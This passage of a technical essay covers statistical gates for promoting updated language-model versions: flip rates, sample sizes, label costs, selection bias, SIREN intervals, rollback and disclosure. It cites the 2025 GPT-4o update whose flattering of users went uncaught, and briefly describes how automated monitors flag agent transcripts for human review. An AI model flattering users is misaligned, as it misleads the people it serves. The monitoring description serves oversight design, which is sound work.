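Flips can arise even when training uses a fixed set of problems. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) split a model's net improvement into its peak gain on each problem and the part it later lost. They saved successful solutions from a reinforcement learning run and trained new copies of the model on them, either in their original order or shuffled. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, the copy trained in the original order gained 15.6 points and lost 7.9. The copy trained on shuffled solutions gained slightly less, 14.0 points, but lost only 3.6, so it ended up more accurate.

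A steady average can also hide continued losses. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes a training run in which accuracy levelled off after roughly 100 steps, while the number of problems the model had once solved but now got wrong kept rising.

### Forbidding every regression

A gate that rejected any challenger with a negative flip would block most useful updates. It would have rejected every update that Xu and Wu or Sheng and Lu measured. The rule also becomes stricter as the test set grows. A challenger that newly fails on only 1% of cases has a 37% chance of showing no negative flips on 100 independent items, but only a 2% chance on 400. Even an unchanged model could fail, because its answers vary from run to run.

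A less strict rule sets a maximum flip rate. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how Xie and colleagues limited the rate to zero or a fixed constant, then relaxed the limit by making it part of the training objective. A cap still counts all flips equally, although a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong trivia answer.

Another option is to keep the incumbent available for risky requests. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of requests most likely to be flips back to the old model. In their three examples, this changed accuracy by only −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points, because the old model got some of those requests wrong when the new one would have answered them correctly. They picked the warning signals after seeing the results, so these figures may be optimistic.

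*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, frozen set of important cases and past failures that a team runs whenever the model or its instructions change. The team checks for problems such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, and does not require the model's text to stay identical. This allows ordinary flips and protects the most important cases, but only against faults that someone has thought to test for. In April 2025, such a set would have caught HH only if it had already included tests for sycophancy.

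## What a trustworthy update gate would require

Suppose a company updates a language model about 50 times a year and wants a gate whose promotions it can trust. The earlier cases supply most of the methods, but the company probably can't apply all of them in their strictest form, so before collecting any test data it has to decide what a promotion should guarantee.

### The claim behind a promotion

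Promoting a new version can mean that it is better than the incumbent, that it is at most a set margin worse than a fixed reference model, or that it is no worse on a list of specific harms. Each claim needs its own test. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did better than the incumbent on the measures OpenAI used, but failed on a harm that the release tests left out.

The gate in this example requires all three. Adding requirements doesn't increase false promotions, because a version that violates any one claim still has to pass the test for that claim, but it does block good versions. If an acceptable challenger has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent harm tests, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% requires a power of about 98% for each test, which takes more than twice as many items.

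Rare harms need their own large tests. To show with 95% confidence that a version makes a certain dangerous error in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, the company needs about 3,000 test conversations in which the error never occurs.

### Items, labels and calls

Testing whether a challenger beats the incumbent takes about 6.18·d/δ² items with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, where d is the share of discordant items and δ is the true gain. The factor of 7.85 given earlier is for a two-sided test. The table assumes that 10% of items are discordant and that both versions answer new items for every decision.

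| Goal | Items per decision | Labels per year | Model calls per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 3 points, 5% error per decision | 690 | 34,000 | 69,000 |
| Detect 1 point, 5% error per decision | 6,200 | 309,000 | 618,000 |
| Detect 1 point, 5% error for the whole year | 15,500 | 773,000 | 1.55 million |

With a 5% error rate per decision, testing 50 worthless challengers in a year would produce 2.5 false promotions on average. The last row divides the 5% among the 50 decisions, so each test runs at the 0.1% level.

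For short questions, labels cost much more than calls. At an assumed cent per call and dollar per label, the last row costs about $15,000 in calls and $773,000 in labels. For agents that work on long tasks, the calls can be the larger expense. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single run of one of the largest tasks in the MirrorCode benchmark cost $2,600 and took 19 days. Comparing two versions on a hundred tasks of that size would cost $520,000 and reliably detect only gains of about 8 points or more.

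### From the first proposal to a rollback

The company first needs a log of every challenger, including those that developers tried and dropped. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the best score is luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated searches in which all the candidates were equally good. With 50 candidates and 500 items, the winner's score was 4.0 points too high on average, and the search appeared to find a better system than a search among three candidates 94% of the time. Corrections such as the deflated hurdle from finance depend on knowing how many candidates were tried. Storing the log is cheap, but developers and automated agents must record even their quick informal tests.

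Developers also need a *development set*, where they can study every answer and try as many ideas as they like. They submit only their best candidate to the selection set, and the company measures progress on a separate audit set. This separation keeps developers from tuning candidates to the items that decide promotions, and keeps chance results on those items out of the reported progress. It requires more labels, and the audit set has to be reasonably large, since Hu and Tang's audit on 64 items still had a typical error of 5.7 points.

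A rule for retiring selection items limits adaptive reuse. Using new items for every decision is safest, but replacing the set after every ten decisions requires far fewer new items. If the proposer learns only whether each challenger passed, the ten decisions can lead to at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different comparisons. Correcting for all of them, and for five sets a year, lowers the significance level of each test to about 0.001%.

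Detecting a one-point gain then takes about 26,100 items per set, or 131,000 labels a year instead of 773,000, with the same 5% limit on the chance of any false promotion during the year. The number of model calls hardly changes, at 1.44 million. REUSE spreads its error budget in a similar way without fixing the number of decisions in advance. With sets this large, lucky incumbents do little to block later updates, because when a version with a true gain of one point passes, its measured gain is only about 0.07 points too high. The company can move retired items to the development set, where their labels keep some value. It should retire a set early if the items leak into training data.

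That calculation works only if the gate hides the scores. Developers then can't see whether a challenger narrowly missed passing or which questions it failed, so they have to diagnose problems on the development set. This did not hold back Bertran and colleagues' research agents, but it may slow developers whose improvements are smaller.

Every ten decisions, the company should also compare the current version with a fixed reference model, such as the one used at the start of the year. This catches drift that no single comparison can detect. Versions ten updates apart disagree more often. If 20% of items are discordant, each audit needs about 2,200 new items for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point loss, with a 5% chance of any false alarm in five audits. Over a year, that takes 11,000 labels and 22,000 calls. As the medical simulations showed, comparison with an old reference can miss the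 loss of gains made since then, so the audit should also include the best earlier version, which can be run on the same items without new labels.

Stored items can't show how users respond to a new version, so checks must continue after deployment. People can review only a small share of the output by hand. When Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones reach human reviewers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Such a review can find serious incidents, but it can't estimate how common a problem is, because reviewers see only the cases that look worst. That estimate requires a random sample. If 2% of conversations have some fault, labeling 1,000 random conversations a week measures the weekly rate with a standard error of about 0.4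 percentage points and requires 52,000 labels a year.

Rollback limits how long a bad promotion can do harm. The company has to keep older versions ready to run, which ties up hardware and engineers' time. It should keep more than one, because OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o restored a version that was also sycophantic. The company also needs a rollback trigger that accounts for repeated checks. A daily alarm with a 5% false-positive rate would go off about 18 times a year even if nothing were wrong. A test that stays valid under continuous checking would avoid most of these false alarms.

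### SIREN and intervals after a search

A company may also want to report how well its search procedure works, with an interval that accounts for the selection. Zhang and colleagues designed SIREN for this purpose. SIREN starts after the search ends, with a frozen shortlist of candidates and a pool of items the search never used.

1. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
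2. Score every candidate on the scoring half, and give each a weight proportional to exp(score/τ). A smaller τ concentrates the weight on the best candidates.
3. Use those weights to average the candidates' scores on the held-out half.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
5. Calculate how much each item contributed to the final estimate, both through the held-out scores and through the weights. Multiply these contributions, after centring them on zero, by random normal numbers and add them up. The spread of the sums over 2,000 repetitions gives the interval.

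The last step uses stored scores, so it needs no further model calls. It also accounts for a source of error that ordinary intervals leave out, which is that the weights depend on the sample of items.

In one simulation with 50 equally good candidates, an ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score contained the true value only 49% of the time, while intervals centred on SIREN's estimate contained it about 95% of the time. The gradual weights matter most when two candidates are close. In another simulation, a version of the method that gave all the weight to each split's winner produced intervals that contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, because small changes in the data kept changing which candidate won.

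The drawback is that the interval describes a weighted mixture of candidates, while a company usually deploys one. With τ at 1 and scores between 0 and 1, as in the main experiments, a candidate that was 5 points better received only about 5% more weight. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the value it was meant to estimate, SIREN's average error was 0.24 points, compared with 0.22 for the winner's raw score. Both correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases.

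SIREN's advantage is therefore that its interval is valid; its score is no more accurate. For a single promotion, a paired test of the chosen challenger on new items is simpler and answers the company's question directly. SIREN is more useful for comparing search methods or budgets, as long as nobody resumes the search after seeing its results.

### What companies disclose

Companies publish *system cards* that describe how they tested a new model. To judge a card's claim that the new model improves on the previous one, a reader would need to know how many challengers the company tried, how many items the comparison included, how often the company had used those items in earlier decisions, and which older version was the reference.

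After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI did not specify how strong the evidence of a behaviour problem must be to block a launch. A company could set that standard before testing, as the FDA recommends for medical software.

Safety frameworks (rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use) mainly concern harms. A model can stay within a fixed safety limit and still be worse than its predecessor. If each update moves a little closer to the limit, the company also needs to compare the model with earlier versions to notice the trend.

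A shared scale can help compare models across several generations. The web page *Epoch AI* describes Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The method estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. This makes a long decline easier to detect, but a single index can't show which tasks got worse, and it doesn't correct for choosing a version that scored well by luck.

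Outside reviewers can check some of what companies keep private. METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they relied on redacted information. An audit of an update gate would also have to withhold some evidence, because publishing the test items would make them useless for later decisions.

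Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Such evaluators could themselves keep the audit items and check the log of challengers without making either public.

### More challengers and fewer useful items

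AI models do a growing share of the work that produces new challengers. According to IT之家's report on Anthropic's measurements, its model Claude led about 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while people supervise. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its records, had Claude investigate how they were done, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of automation. The 26% measures work, not the number of challengers, and the ratings come from the same family of models whose contribution they measure.

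Meanwhile, tests are becoming too easy more quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models now take only months to saturate evaluations meant to challenge them for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR can measure without new tasks.

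A larger number of challengers is the easier problem to manage. If a company chose 5,000 challengers in advance instead of 50 and tested them all on one selection set, it would need 26,100 items rather than 15,500 to detect a one-point gain. That is 69% more labels, though the number of model calls would grow far more. Screening on the development set can further reduce the number of submissions, however many ideas the agents produce.

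Saturation is harder to fix because adding more easy items doesn't help. If the incumbent answers 98% of a set correctly, no challenger can gain more than 2 points, and most items provide no evidence about which version is better. For long agent tasks, which are expensive to write and run, the number of challengers is probably growing faster than the supply of useful items. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this but can't confirm it without counts of challengers and useful items.

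### When switching pays

Even a challenger that is truly better may not be worth deploying yet. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that gains access to a new source of data. The incumbent was trained on many old cases that lack the new information, while the challenger was trained on only a few recent cases that include it. At each review, the company can switch, discard the challenger or keep collecting data. Collecting more data improves the challenger but leaves the company less time to benefit from it.

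Suppose the model will be in use for T periods with n cases in each, and the challenger's gain per case is G(t) if the company trains and deploys it at time t. The value of switching at that time is

n·(T − t)·G(t) − c·n·T − c_s,

where c is the cost of the new data per case and c_s is a one-time switching cost. Neither cost term depends on t. The best time to switch is therefore when (T − t)·G(t) is largest, and the costs decide only whether switching is worthwhile at all.

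For example, suppose the challenger leads the incumbent by 2 − 4/√t points after t weeks, and the company will replace the whole system after 100 weeks. The challenger catches up in week 4, but the best time to switch is week 25, when it leads by 1.2 points. The company then gets that lead for the remaining 75 weeks, a total of 90 point-weeks. Switching in week 9 would give 61 point-weeks, and switching in week 50 would give 72.

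Nobody knows the learning curve in advance, so Digalakis and colleagues compared several decision rules on peer-to-peer loans. The incumbent used seven facts about each loan and borrower, and the challenger used 29. Each rule allowed up to eight reviews of the challenger as its data grew from 500 to 127,500 loans. The best time to switch was usually the fourth review in one scenario and the sixth in the other.

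A rule based only on current performance, with a margin for error, sometimes discarded good challengers because their early scores were noisy. A single review at a fixed time worked well only if that time happened to be right. The most reliable rule also estimated how fast the challenger was improving, and delayed the decision if the likely improvement was worth the wait. Its results stayed close to those of a decision-maker who knew the future.

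In the model, the company can switch only once and can't switch back. A company that updates a language model every week has less reason to wait, because it can promote a good version now and a better one later.

### The case for a looser gate

A strict gate can lose more by rejecting real improvements than it saves by blocking false promotions. The table shows this for 50 challengers a year, each tested on 690 new items, assuming that their true gains over the current incumbent are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point.

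| Rule | Lead required | Yearly change if the average challenger is neutral | Yearly change if the average challenger is 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead | above 0 points | +12.7 points | −2.7 points |
| 5% error per decision | 2.0 points | +5.7 points | +0.7 points |
| 5% error for the whole year | 3.7 points | +0.8 points | +0.1 points |

If the average challenger is neutral, promoting every version that beats the incumbent in the backtest leads to about 25 promotions a year. About seven of them are false, but the gains from the real improvements far outweigh the losses. The strictest rule promotes fewer than one version every two years and misses almost all of the possible gain. The forest-cover experiment and Feng and colleagues' medical simulations gave similar results.

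If the average challenger is one point worse than the incumbent, the loose rule promotes about 13 challengers a year, eight of them falsely, and the model gets worse. Hu and Tang's later rewrites were often of this kind. The loose rule also lets a point gained offset a point lost, which is wrong for serious harms. A company could therefore accept any lead in accuracy while keeping strict tests for the listed harms, and use the fixed reference model to detect a decline.

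Whether the loose or strict rule is better depends mainly on how good the average challenger is, which the company can estimate from its own log. When every test uses new items, the average measured gain of all submitted challengers, including the rejected ones, has no selection bias. Under the table's assumptions, this average has a standard error of about 0.35 points after 20 decisions, which is usually small enough to tell whether challengers are on average as good as the incumbent or one point worse.
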